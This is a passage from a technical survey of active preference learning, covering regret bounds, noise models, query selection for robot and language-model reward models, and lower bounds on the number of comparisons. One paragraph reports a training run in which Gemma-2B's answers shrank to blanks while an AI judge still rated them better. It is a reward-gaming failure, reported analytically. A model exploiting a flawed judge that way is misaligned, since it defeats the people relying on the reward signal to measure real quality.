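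When the learner chooses a poor pair, the remaining utilities therefore disagree on it, and asking about it can reduce that disagreement. The eluder dimension limits how long large disagreements can last. The ordinary version doesn't suit comparisons because it can grow with κ even for simple classes, as an earlier result shows. Ben Yahmed and colleagues replaced it with a locally sensitive eluder dimension, d_σ, which measures errors on past pairs by log-loss and multiplies the squared error in a new gap by the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the true gap. An error of 0.5 at a tie counts as 0.06, while an error of 5 in a gap of 10 counts as 0.001 because the answer was already almost certain. For linear utilities, d_σ is of order d up to a logarithm, and for kernels it is at most of order γ_T, with no factor of κ in either case.

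Their theorem bounds the regret by order

√(T·log N·d_σ) + κ·log N·d_σ².

The first term doesn't contain κ because two outcomes that are both close to the best are also nearly tied. The gap between A and B can't exceed twice the regret of the round, so the curve is flat only in rounds with high regret, and the second term accounts for those rounds. For linear utilities the bound becomes d√T + κd³, and its first term matches a known lower bound. For kernels it becomes γ_T·√T + κ·γ_T³.

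For a Matérn kernel with two measurements and ν = 5, γ_T grows like T^(1/6). The last column below leaves out constants, logarithms and κ, so it compares only rates.

| Method | Regret bound | Queries for an average regret of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| POP-BO | (γ_T·T)^(3/4) | 100,000,000 |
| MaxMinLCB | κ²·γ_T·√T | 1,000 |
| Elimination in rounds | √(γ_T·T) | 250 |
| GINOP | γ_T·√T + κ·γ_T³ | 1,000 |

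GINOP covers more classes, but its guarantee for kernels is weaker than Kayal and colleagues' by a factor of √γ_T. It may also be hard to run for general classes, because each round must search over all pairs and all remaining utilities. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave an efficient version to future work.

In tests with 30 outcomes and 2,000 rounds, averaged over 20 trials, GINOP had lower regret than three methods for linear utilities. It also had lower regret than POP-BO and MaxMinLCB on a bumpy one-dimensional function, and than both neural methods on a cosine-shaped utility. The elimination method of Kayal and colleagues did about as well as GINOP. Thirty outcomes form only 435 pairs, so a learner could have asked about each pair more than four times. The tests are therefore little evidence of how GINOP performs on very large sets of outcomes. Another limitation is that every simulated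 person followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

### Are comparisons as efficient as scores?

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons is statistically as efficient as learning from direct scores. Kayal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for kernels, but call their argument informal because the known lower bound for scores assumes a different kind of noise.

The claim is plausible for near-ties. As Kayal and colleagues point out, a Bradley–Terry answer shows which of two noisy scores is higher, if the noise in each follows a Gumbel distribution. At a tie, the answer contains half as much statistical (Fisher) information about the gap as the two scores themselves, and a factor of two does not change how regret grows. At a gap of 10, however, the answer contains only about 1/11,000 as much information as the scores, so comparisons become efficient only after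 the learner has found outcomes close to the best.

The term κd³ accounts for the regret before that. For a linear utility, the main term d√T overtakes it only when T exceeds κ²d⁴. With ten features, this takes about 900,000 rounds if utilities lie in [−1, 1] and about five trillion if they lie in [−5, 5]. In the linear experiment with ten features, utilities lay between −2 and 2, so κ could be as high as 57 and κd³ as high as 57,000. Regret over the 2,000 rounds cannot exceed 8,000 for any learner. The theorem therefore gave no useful guarantee in that experiment, and GINOP's good results there are separate evidence in its favor.

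They also suggest that the κ term makes the bounds looser than they need to be. None of these papers shows that the term is necessary, and a learner can often avoid lopsided comparisons by pairing good outcomes with each other early on. The evidence supports the claim that comparisons are as efficient as scores in the long run for people who follow the Bradley–Terry model, but it does not show that 50 comparisons could replace 50 scores.

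All of these bounds also require preferences without cycles, because with a cycle there may be no best outcome to measure regret against. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead measures regret against a random mixture of outcomes that no alternative beats more than half the time, adjusted by a penalty that keeps the mixture from becoming too extreme.

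### What low regret leaves unknown

A learner with low regret has to stop asking about bad outcomes, so it may never learn how bad they are. Suppose its total regret over 10,000 rounds is 200. Any pair that includes a song at least 2 units below the best adds at least 1 unit of regret, so at most 200 of the 10,000 questions can include such a song. If there are 1,000 of these songs, the learner has never asked about most of them.

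A regret bound does not guarantee that the learner can rank the worse options. A service that only plays the best songs doesn't need that ranking, but it will if those songs become unavailable. The weights on the attributes may also remain uncertain. If all of a tenant's favourite flats are close to work, comparisons among those flats reveal little about how much extra quiet would make up for a long commute.

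Measuring the whole utility function conflicts with keeping regret low. If a learner spends a tenth of its rounds on random pairs with an average regret of 3, its average regret over all rounds is at least 0.3. A study that needs accurate weights, such as one that combines many people's views on organ allocation, should accept the higher regret, especially since its participants only imagine the outcomes.

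## Reward models for robots and language models

A reward model is a utility function used to train another system. It scores a robot's movements or a language model's answers, and training adjusts that system to earn higher scores. Training can lead to outcomes that nobody has compared, so the reward model has to score bad and unfamiliar outcomes correctly as well as good ones. Low regret while asking questions does not ensure accurate scores across all these outcomes.

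Most reward models for language are neural networks. The last layer still computes w·φ(x), but the network learns the feature map φ as well as the weights w. Designers therefore don't have to guess which features matter or interact, but binary search depends on a known φ, which the learner no longer has.

### Choosing robot movements

Robotics researchers began by assuming that the reward depended on known features of a trajectory, such as a car's speed. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues assumed that the reward was linear in those features. They built each pair of trajectories so that either answer would remove as much of the version space as possible. In 2020, Erdem Bıyık and colleagues modeled the reward with a Gaussian process instead, which allows it to be nonlinear in the features.

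When answers are noisy, measuring how much of the version space an answer removes can mislead a learner. Suppose the learner asks someone to compare a trajectory with itself. Under Bradley–Terry, either answer has a probability of one half whatever w is, so the answer multiplies the probability of every candidate w by one half. The measure counts this as removing half of the version space, even though the candidates remain as likely relative to each other as before. Information gain correctly scores this query at zero.

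### Pairs that a person can judge

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, object that most methods treat all answers as equally reliable. They use the ideal-point model. Let a and b be the squared distances from the person's ideal w to items p and q. In their confidence-aware model, the person misjudges each squared distance by a random error whose standard deviation is σ₀ times that squared distance. They take the probability of choosing p to be

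P(p over q) = F((b − a)/(σ₀·√(a² + b²))),

where F can be the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose a learner estimates that someone's ideal room temperature is 20 °C, when it is really 21 °C. With σ₀ = 0.3, the person chooses 20.1 °C over 19.9 °C 71% of the time and 21 °C over 19 °C 97% of the time. They choose 30 °C over 10 °C only 71% of the time, because both are far from the ideal. If the noise did not depend on distance, the last answer would be the most reliable of the three.

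Nadagouda and colleagues' formula makes answers unreliable when both items are about equally far from the ideal, although they describe this as difficulty comparing very different items. Under the formula, the person would choose 21 °C over 60 °C 97% of the time, even though these temperatures differ more than 10 °C and 30 °C do.

The formula depends only on the ratio of a to b, so shrinking every distance tenfold leaves the probability unchanged. A search that approaches the ideal therefore avoids the near-ties that require so many repeats under Bradley–Terry noise. The formula seems too optimistic very close to the ideal, where it predicts a 92% chance that the person chooses 20.99 °C over 21.02 °C, though hardly anyone could feel the difference.

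Their method, Info-Synth, aims for the pair with the highest information gain without scoring a long list of candidates:

1. Put the midpoint of the pair at the current average estimate of w, so that each answer is equally likely.
2. Separate the two items along the direction in which w is most uncertain.
3. Search for the separation that would make the answer most predictable to someone who knew w.

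Each item is roughly √V from the midpoint, where V is the total variance of the estimate. If the variances along two axes are 4 and 1, that distance is about 2.2. Once both variances have fallen by a factor of 100, it is about 0.22. These steps are well motivated but not proven optimal, because other pairs can also split the answers evenly and the argument for step 2 relies on maximising a proxy for the information gain.

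When questions can only use items from a fixed list, replacing each item in the ideal pair with the nearest listed one can change the pair's midpoint and direction. Nadagouda and colleagues instead rank whole pairs. They estimate how much information each pair would lose compared with the ideal one when there are few dimensions. When there are many, they use a score that needs less computation and penalises differences from the ideal midpoint, direction or separation. They then compute the information gain only for the best-ranked pairs.

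The first tests of Info-Synth used simulated people with random ideal points and asked 100 queries in each of five trials. In four dimensions, Info-Synth located the ideal point more accurately than random pairs did. It also beat the search method of Chumbalov and colleagues when σ₀ was 0.1 and roughly tied with it when σ₀ was 0.001. That method assumes a different noise model, so the comparison favours Info-Synth. With a fixed list of items in ten dimensions, ranking whole pairs worked as well as scoring every pair and took less time. Using nearest neighbours worked well with 500 items but stalled with 100.

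The second test used existing data from three people, who had each compared between 837 and 1,874 pairs of text summaries. A language model turned each summary into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to 128. The ranking method predicted preferences about as well as scoring every pair and took much less computing time to choose queries, but it did not reduce the number of labels needed.

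The third test tuned three settings of a simulated wheeled robot to follow a curved path. A program compared the results by how far the robot strayed, and made more mistakes when they were nearly tied. Info-Synth did best in every test, although choosing from a pool sometimes matched it. The program's answers did not follow the confidence-aware formula, so the method worked despite some misspecification. The new response model was introduced so that people would answer the constructed pairs more reliably, but none of the three tests measured whether they do.

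### Choosing answers for language models

A comparison for a language model usually shows two answers to the same prompt. In the four experiments below, the preferences came from another model instead of people, which made it affordable to collect tens of thousands of them.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, adapted a method from classical statistics called D-optimal design. They treat the output of the network's second-to-last layer as a fixed φ. For a set of pairs with differences Δ, the information about the last layer's weights is

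I = Σ p(1 − p)·ΔΔᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. The rule picks the set of pairs for which the determinant of I is largest. With two features, a pair that differs by 1 on the first feature only and another that differs by 1 on the second only give a determinant of 0.0625 if both are predicted ties. Asking about the first pair twice gives zero, because the answers reveal nothing about the second weight. Replacing the second pair with one that differs by 3, but whose winner is 99% certain, gives 0.022. The rule therefore favours varied pairs whose answers are still in doubt.

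Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, including random choice, on two datasets with answers from three language models. Two versions of D-optimal design gave the most accurate rankings of new answers and varied least between runs. Choosing pairs in smaller batches helped, and comparing answers to different prompts usually did too. They plotted accuracy against the number of labels but did not report how many labels D-optimal design saved.

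*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs, and gives a problem-dependent bound on the number of labels.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that large predicted gaps worked better. They had 30 language models answer each prompt, and used a group of small networks to estimate each answer's utility and the uncertainty about it. A selection rule then picked two answers for a language model to judge. They proposed two rules:

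- **DRTS** draws two plausible utilities at random, then takes the best answer under one and the worst under the other.
- **DeltaUCB** takes the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible. If three answers have utilities of 3 ± 0.5, 1 ± 0.5 and 1.5 ± 2, it compares the first with the third, whose gap could be as large as 4.

They used the resulting comparisons both to train a reward model and to run direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the chosen answers without training a separate reward model. The table shows the gain in benchmark score over the starting model.

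| Selection rule | Language model after DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Large against small Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, asking about the most uncertain pair was no better than random choice for reward models. MaxMinLCB, one of the methods with a regret bound, was worse than random choice for both the language model and the reward model. It tends to compare two good answers, which keeps regret low but provides little information about bad ones.

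For DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat 60,000 random ones. Reward models gained much less. They needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on the complete original dataset, and random pairs already worked well. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than large gaps for reward models. Random pairs also worked well with two alternatives to DPO, but only with large datasets.

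Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reported a larger saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, where fewer than 20,000 simulated choices matched conventional training on 200,000. Their algorithm generates several answers to each prompt and uses the uncertainty about their utilities to decide which two to compare. It also updates the language model and reward model after every 64 choices, and adds a small positive nudge to each training signal to keep performance from collapsing. The conventional method gathers all its comparisons from the model before training it, so the tenfold saving cannot be credited to the choice of questions alone. The researchers also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices by extrapolating their curves.

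### Where random pairs did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied only how the questions were chosen and kept the rest of the training fixed. Each model was trained with DPO on pairs of its own answers. The active rule selected the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap between the two answers. The study tested four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using several judges.

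The active rule had no consistent advantage over random choice, so it saved no labels. In one test of harmlessness, a model trained on random pairs beat its starting version in 85% of comparisons, compared with only 66% for the same model trained on pairs the active rule chose. Each round of choosing and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random choice.

Active choice did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With two of the judges, random pairs lowered its average score on general tests by 10 and 12 percentage points, while actively chosen pairs left it almost unchanged. Each average covers three runs with widely varying scores, so one or two collapsed runs may account for the drops.

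The judge can also cause collapse. In one run, Gemma-2B's answers became shorter until all 16 sampled answers were blank. The judge still rated the trained model above the original in more than 70% of comparisons, and asking better questions cannot correct a judge that rewards blank answers.

Differences in the available answers may explain why Oh and colleagues found little benefit and Melikidze and colleagues found a lot. Thirty models of different sizes produce some very good and some very bad answers, so there are many pairs with large gaps in quality for a rule to select. Several answers from one model are more alike, so a random pair may be nearly as useful as the best one. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

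### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers

These experiments usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, whether or not the preferences follow one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, the fit finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

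Suppose people choose answer A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and C over A 80% of the time. No utility function can produce this cycle. If the data include all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. If the data include only A against B and B against C, the model fits both perfectly, with a utility gap of ln 4 between the answers in each pair. It then predicts that people choose A over C 94% of the time, when they actually do so 20% of the time.

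An active learner chooses how often to ask about each pair. If its model is wrong, this choice affects the utility function it learns, and more answers of the same kind will not correct the result.

Pukdee and colleagues also find that Bradley–Terry is right if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers are drawn independently from distributions p₊ and p₋, respectively. The utility is then ln(p₊/p₋), so an answer three times as common among winners as among losers has a utility of ln 3, or about 1.1. Independence can fail if someone writes each winning answer by editing the losing one.

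The formula may explain why comparing answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a small one produced a poor reward model. If every winner comes from the large model and every loser from the small one, the fitted utility measures how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given answer. That may not help much in predicting which of two answers from other models is better. Melikidze and colleagues similarly blame that dataset's lack of variety.

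### Wide gaps and connected comparisons

A learned utility ranks two answers correctly if its error in their utility gap is smaller than the gap. Let E be the average squared error in the gaps. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction E/k² of pairs have an error above k, so

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a gap of at least k) − E/k².

If E is 0.01 and 90% of pairs have a gap of at least 0.5, the learned utility ranks at least 86% of pairs correctly. With the same E and gaps half as wide, the guarantee falls to 74%.

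Pukdee and colleagues bound E by a term of order C/λ. C measures the flexibility of the class of utilities and shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows, while λ measures how well the comparisons connect the outcomes. For any two utilities in the class, we can divide their average squared disagreement about the utility gaps between compared outcomes by the variance of their difference over the test outcomes, and λ is the smallest value of this ratio. For linear utilities, λ is the smallest eigenvalue in Zhu and colleagues' bound.

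If the data never compare one group of answers with another, the learner can raise the utility of the whole first group without changing any prediction about the data, so λ is zero. For ten answers, each with its own utility, comparing all pairs equally often gives a λ of about 2.2. Comparing only neighbours in a chain gives about 0.11, because small errors add up from one end to the other. The chain's bound on E is therefore 20 times larger. For typical classes C shrinks like 1/√n, so making up for this could take 400 times as many comparisons. For linear utilities the bound shrinks like 1/n, so 20 times as many would be enough.

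Wider gaps also have a cost, because they raise κ, the constant from the regret bounds, and that weakens this bound too.

In simulations with small neural networks, spacing the true utilities more evenly made the ranking easier to learn, especially from few comparisons. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was poor, but good connectivity did not guarantee an accurate ranking. Choosing the losing answers to improve connectivity helped only when the gaps were already wide. When the preferences did not follow Bradley–Terry, the network approached the predicted best fit, but after 131,072 comparisons its probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the preferences did follow Bradley–Terry.

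Pukdee and colleagues then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested all the models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

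SHP had the narrowest gaps, but training on it gave higher accuracy than training on either safety dataset. This fits the theory, since SHP was much better connected to the test set. PKU-SafeRLHF fits less well, because it gave slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The four datasets also differ in subject matter, so they are only modest evidence that connectivity caused the differences in accuracy.

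### Which guarantees carry over to neural networks

The result about the closest Bradley–Terry fit applies to any class of utilities, including neural networks. The error bound does too, provided that utilities are bounded, the comparisons are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and training finds the network that fits best. An active learner's comparisons are not independent draws, because its questions depend on earlier answers, and ordinary training may not find the best fit. Estimates of λ for a network are also uncertain, because a numerical search may miss the two utilities that give the smallest ratio.

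The guarantees for binary search do not apply when φ is learned, because they require each answer to cut the space of weights with a plane, which happens only when φ is fixed. At best, the learner can recover a network's scores but not its weights, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights and leaves every score the same.

The theory behind D-optimal design applies only to the last layer, and only while the features stay fixed. Shen and colleagues retrain the whole network after each batch, so pairs that gave precise estimates of the old last layer's weights may leave the new weights uncertain. They conjecture that the method works because the language model's representation of an answer is already close to a good set of linear features.

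The regret bounds for neural networks apply only to very wide networks. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves a regret bound for a simplified version of language-model training that leaves out the prompts.

The uncertainty estimates that guide many of these rules have no such guarantee. Melikidze and colleagues measure uncertainty by the disagreement among small networks that all take their input from the same frozen language model. If that input omits something people care about, the networks can agree on a wrong prediction, and the low disagreement gives the learner no reason to ask about that comparison.

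## Lower bounds on the number of questions

Most of the query counts so far are upper bounds, meaning that a particular method succeeds with that many queries. A better method might need far fewer. A lower bound applies to every possible method, so it limits how far the number of queries can be reduced.

### Counting the possible answers

Suppose a person has one of M possible utility functions and the learner has to find out which. Each query has two possible answers, so Q queries can produce at most 2^Q different series of answers, even if the learner chooses each query based on earlier answers. The learner's conclusion depends only on the series it receives. If M is larger than 2^Q, at least two of the utility functions produce the same series, and the learner must be wrong about at least one of them. It therefore needs at least log2 M queries.

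Letting the learner guess hardly reduces the number of questions it needs. If all M functions are equally likely, a learner with Q answers identifies the correct function with probability at most 2^Q/M, so allowing it to be wrong half the time saves only one question. Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) proved a general form of this result in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, for learners that can ask any yes-or-no question and choose their questions at random.

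Most utilities vary continuously, so M is infinite, but the learner needs only an approximation. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a person's utility for money by its increments between fixed amounts. If the amounts are £0, £100, £200, £300 and £400, with a utility of 0 for the lowest and 1 for the highest, the four increments are non-negative and sum to 1, so any three determine the fourth. The possible values of those three form a tetrahedron with a volume of 1/6.

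Suppose the learner's estimate has to be within 0.01 of the true point in this tetrahedron. After Q answers, the learner can give at most 2^Q different estimates, and each is accurate enough only for people whose true points lie inside a ball of radius 0.01 around it. These balls have to cover the tetrahedron. Each has a volume of about 0.0000042, so covering the tetrahedron takes at least 39,789 balls. Since log2 39,789 is about 15.3, the learner needs to ask at least 16 questions.

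Binary search comes close to the lower bound of 16 questions. To test whether the second increment exceeds t, the learner can offer a choice between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of £200 or nothing, and the second gives an even chance of £100 or a ticket that pays £400 with probability t. If the person values a gamble at its average utility, they prefer the first exactly when the increment is larger than t. Asking seven of these questions for each of the three increments leaves a total error of at most 0.007, so the true minimum lies between 16 and 21. If all the remaining utilities must lie within 0.01 of each other, the volume bound rises to 19, and the more general method of Wei and colleagues guarantees this precision after 78 questions.

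### Metric entropy

The covering number N(ε) of a class of utilities is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover it, and log2 N(ε) is its metric entropy. Kulkarni and colleagues proved that the metric entropy, rounded up, is exactly the number of yes-or-no questions a learner needs to guarantee that it finds a person's utility to within ε. The learner can list the centres of the balls, ask whether the utility is within ε of any centre in the first half of the list, and repeat with the half that remains. A learner limited to comparisons needs at least this many questions and may need more, because comparing two outcomes may not answer the question the learner would need to ask.

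For m weights that sum to 1, N(ε) grows like (1/ε)^(m−1), so the lower bound grows like m log(1/ε). With six features and ε = 0.05, the volume argument gives a lower bound of 14 queries, while the m log(√m/ε) search of Ge and colleagues takes 25. The bound is weak when ε is not much smaller than 1/√m. For example, with 1,000 weights, a learner that asks no questions and guesses that all the weights are equal is within 0.05 of most of the possible weight vectors. Its estimate of the utility can still be far off, because 1,000 small errors can add up.

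Learning an unknown curve takes many more questions than learning a single weight. Say we know only that a person's utility for money, with both scales running from 0 to 1, never falls and never has a slope above 2 (a Lipschitz condition). We can build 2^50 such curves by dividing the line u(x) = x into 50 equal pieces and adding to each a tent of height 0.01 that points up or down. Any two of these curves are 0.02 apart somewhere, so no estimate can stay less than 0.01 from both everywhere. Keeping the error below 0.01 everywhere therefore means identifying one curve out of 2^50, which takes at least 50 questions. Keeping it below 0.001 takes at least 500. The bound grows like 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, whereas one more decimal place in a single weight takes only about 3.3 more questions.

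With d features, the tents stand on the cells of a grid, and their number grows like (1/ε)^d. The table gives lower bounds for ten features between 0 and 1 when the error must stay below 0.1 or 0.01 for every outcome. In the first row, the learner knows all ten curves and must learn only their weights, which lie between 0 and 1. In the other rows, the utility is a sum of unknown terms, and changing one feature by some amount changes each term by at most that amount.

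| Utility over ten features | Error below 0.1 | Error below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Known curves, unknown weights | 38 | 71 |
| Additive, unknown curves | 50 | 500 |
| Additive, plus three known pairs that interact | 125 | 8,000 |
| Any pair may interact | 1,175 | 113,000 |
| Unrestricted | 10 million | 10^17 |

At the lower accuracy, five tents fit along each feature. Ten separate curves therefore allow 50 independent choices between up and down, and each interacting pair adds 5 × 5 = 25. An unrestricted utility over all ten features allows 5^10. Additivity keeps the count small because the numbers of choices for each feature are added instead of multiplied. A few interactions increase the count only a little if each involves few features.

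Weaker assumptions can leave too many possible utilities to tell apart with few questions. Suppose the learner knows only that more of a feature is never worse. Among the 252 outcomes with exactly five of ten yes-or-no features, any subset could then be good and the rest bad. The same holds for the Choquet integral. The learner may therefore need 252 questions, and this number roughly doubles with each extra feature. Zilberstein and colleagues used outcomes of this kind to prove their exponential bound for monotone utilities.

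Metric entropy also limits how much active learning can reduce the number of questions. Kulkarni and colleagues found that when the learner sorts examples into two classes and knows how often each example occurs, choosing questions freely saves little more than a factor of 1/ε over random examples. This saving is large when the metric entropy is m log(1/ε), but makes little difference when it is (1/ε)^10.

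### What a noisy answer is worth

A noisy answer supplies less than one bit. Suppose the learner knows that the utility gap is Δ but not which option it favours. Under Bradley–Terry, the answer is right with probability about 1/2 + Δ/4 when Δ is small, and it supplies about

1 − h(1/2 + Δ/4) ≈ 0.18·Δ² bits,

where h is entropy, as in the formula for information gain. A gap of 0.1 gives 0.0018 bits. Being 95% sure which option the person prefers takes 0.71 bits, and several answers together supply at most the sum of their separate amounts, so the learner needs about 400 answers or more. A majority vote takes about 1,100. A learner that stops as soon as one option leads by 30 answers needs about 540 on average. All of these numbers grow like 1/Δ².

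This is why Ge and colleagues had to exclude data dominated by near-ties from their guarantee for random pairs. If the data repeat a single pair on which people choose the better option with probability 1/2 + t, settling that pair takes on the order of 1/t² answers, and t can be as small as one likes. (Their proof uses the weaker figure of 1/t.)

Even if the learner avoids near-ties, the number of answers it needs grows with the square of the accuracy. In the earlier example of the flats, where quiet has weight w and closeness to work has weight 1 − w, raising w by 0.01 changes the utility gap of any pair by at most 0.02. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, then implies that the standard error after n Bradley–Terry answers is at least 1/√n, so reducing it to 1/256 takes at least 65,536 answers. Repeatedly comparing the quietest flat with the one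 closest to work took about 68,000, so a better choice of questions could have saved at most about 4%.

Wide gaps in utility can also make a ranking harder to learn. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who see three or more items and name only their favourite. Its lower bound shows that learning the full ranking becomes impossible as the chance of the least popular item winning falls to zero. Saha and Gopalan's earlier bound, of order k/ε² for k items, doesn't depend on that chance because their measure of error tolerates swapping two items that hardly anyone picks.

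### When the learner cannot build its own pairs

A learner can reach the counting bound only if each question splits the remaining possibilities roughly in half, and a fixed pool may not contain such questions. Dasgupta gave an example with points on a circle, where the learner has to find the line that separates positive points from negative ones. The same geometry can arise when a person chooses between flats. In each of 100 pairs, flat B is one kilometre from flat A, and its rent is higher by the same amount. The direction from A to B is different in each pair, and the 100 directions are evenly spaced. The person wants to live further in one of these directions and cares just enough to pay the extra rent if B lies exactly that way, so they choose B in one pair and A in the other 99.

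There are 100 possible people of this kind, one for each direction. Each time the person chooses A, the learner rules out only one possibility, so it may need 99 queries, although 7 would be enough if each answer halved the possibilities (log2 100 is less than 7). In general, if each exception covers a fraction ε of the pool, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε queries.

A learner that can build its own pairs would set the two rents equal. Each answer then shows which half of the compass contains the preferred direction, and seven answers identify it. A pool works as well if it contains enough pairs with equal rents. But if only a fraction τ of pairs have equal rents, the learner needs a pool of at least about 1/τ pairs to find one.

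The number of questions needed also depends on the person. Someone who cares more about direction might choose B in a fifth of the pairs. It then takes about five random queries to find one of those pairs, and binary search finds both ends of the range. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman warn that 1/ε lower bounds "should be interpreted carefully" and prove that active learning still helps as ε becomes small. In the flat example, the number of questions needed to find the first B depends on the person but not on ε. The number needed for the binary search grows logarithmically as ε shrinks, so for any one person it eventually makes up most of the total.

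*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) restates a rule that Hanneke and Yang proved in 2015. The rule depends on the star number, which is the size of the largest set of pairs where, for some reference person, each pair has another person who disagrees with the reference person on that pair and agrees on the rest of the set. With noise-free answers, a learner that chooses its questions from a pool can always reduce the number of questions exponentially if and only if the star number is finite. The star number is infinite when there are flats in every possible direction.

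### Asking which preference is stronger

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, avoided this limit by adding a second kind of question. For example, a learner that predicts which restaurants a diner likes can ask whether the diner liked a restaurant, and also which of two restaurants they liked more. If the basic question is already a comparison, the equivalent second question is whether the person prefers A to B more strongly than they prefer C to D.

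When the learner asks in which of two pairs the person favours A more strongly, the answer is the sign of w·(Δ1 − Δ2), where Δ1 and Δ2 are the pairs' feature differences. The learner therefore gets the answer to a comparison that the pool may not contain. In the flat example, the difference in rent is the same in every pair, so it cancels out. If B lies to the north in one pair and to the south in the other, the answer shows whether the preferred direction is in the northern or the southern half. Seven such questions, all using pairs from the original pool, identify the direction.

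Whether this works depends on the inference dimension, the smallest k such that, for any k pairs in the pool and any utility in the class, the answer to at least one pair follows from the choices and strength comparisons among the others. With one unknown weight, each answer shows which side of a threshold the weight is on, so one of any three answers follows from the other two, and k is 3. For lines that divide points in a plane, as in the flat example, k is at most 7.

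Kane and colleagues' algorithm repeats three steps until no pairs remain:

1. Draw 4k random pairs from those whose answers are still unknown.
2. Ask for the person's choice in each, and sort the pairs by strength of preference.
3. Deduce the answers to as many other pairs as possible.

Suppose the learner adds one more random pair to the 4k in a round. As long as at least k pairs remain, it can set aside one whose answer follows from the others, so it can do this at least 3k + 1 times. The extra pair is equally likely to be any of the 4k + 1, so its answer follows from the rest with a probability of more than 3/4. Each round therefore settles more than 3/4 of the remaining pairs on average. For a pool of n pairs, the number of rounds grows like log n, and the total number of questions like k log k·log n.

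If the inference dimension is greater than k, there is a set of k pairs and a person whose answer on each pair cannot be inferred from their answers on the others. Each question involves at most two pairs, so the learner needs at least k/2 questions to learn all k answers. If the inference dimension is infinite, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε questions in the worst case.

For utilities that are linear in d features, Kane and colleagues proved that the inference dimension k is finite under either of two conditions. If the features take whole-number values up to some N, k is of order d·log(Nd). If the smallest utility gap in the pool is at least a fraction η of the largest, k is of order d·log d·log(1/η).

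Without such a condition, strength questions can fail with as few as three features. In Kane and colleagues' counterexample, the pairs grow in size so quickly that a later pair always produces the stronger preference, whatever the weights, so the learner knows the answers to the strength questions in advance. In their formula, each pair must be more than seven times the size of the one before, so the largest of 100 pairs would be about 10^90 times the size of the smallest. A real pool is very unlikely to have sizes like these.

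The positive result also has limited use for ordinary pools. With six features and η = 0.01, the proof gives k = 190 and about 16,000·log2 n questions, which is fewer than one question per pair only if the pool contains more than about 300,000 pairs. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) considers the average over random samples instead of the worst case, and obtains nearly logarithmic counts in higher dimensions under mild conditions on the distribution of examples. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) uses the same average-case measure.

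Strength questions are also harder for people to answer. Unlike noise-free choices among sure outcomes, the answers provide information about the spacing of utilities, but only if people can judge that spacing. Near-ties are a problem here too, since two preferences can be almost equally strong. Kane and colleagues assume perfect answers and leave noisy ones to future work.

### If the learner can build any question

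A learner that can build its questions freely needs on the order of log(1/ε) questions, rather than 1/ε, to learn a line that divides points in a plane. Wang and Dughmi give a short geometric proof in which at most seven questions settle the labels of at least a twelfth of the remaining points. Others have proved logarithmic bounds in higher dimensions. These results assume more freedom than a learner that compares outcomes has, because no pair of outcomes produces certain feature differences, for example when one feature is the product of dependents and youth.

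For some classes of utility functions, letting the learner construct its own questions doesn't help. Suppose someone is comfortable only within a narrow range of temperatures and equally uncomfortable at all others. If the range covers a fraction ε of the scale, the learner may have to try on the order of 1/ε temperatures before it finds a comfortable one. An ideal-point utility is easier to learn because it rises towards the ideal from both sides, so even a comparison of two bad temperatures shows which way to go.

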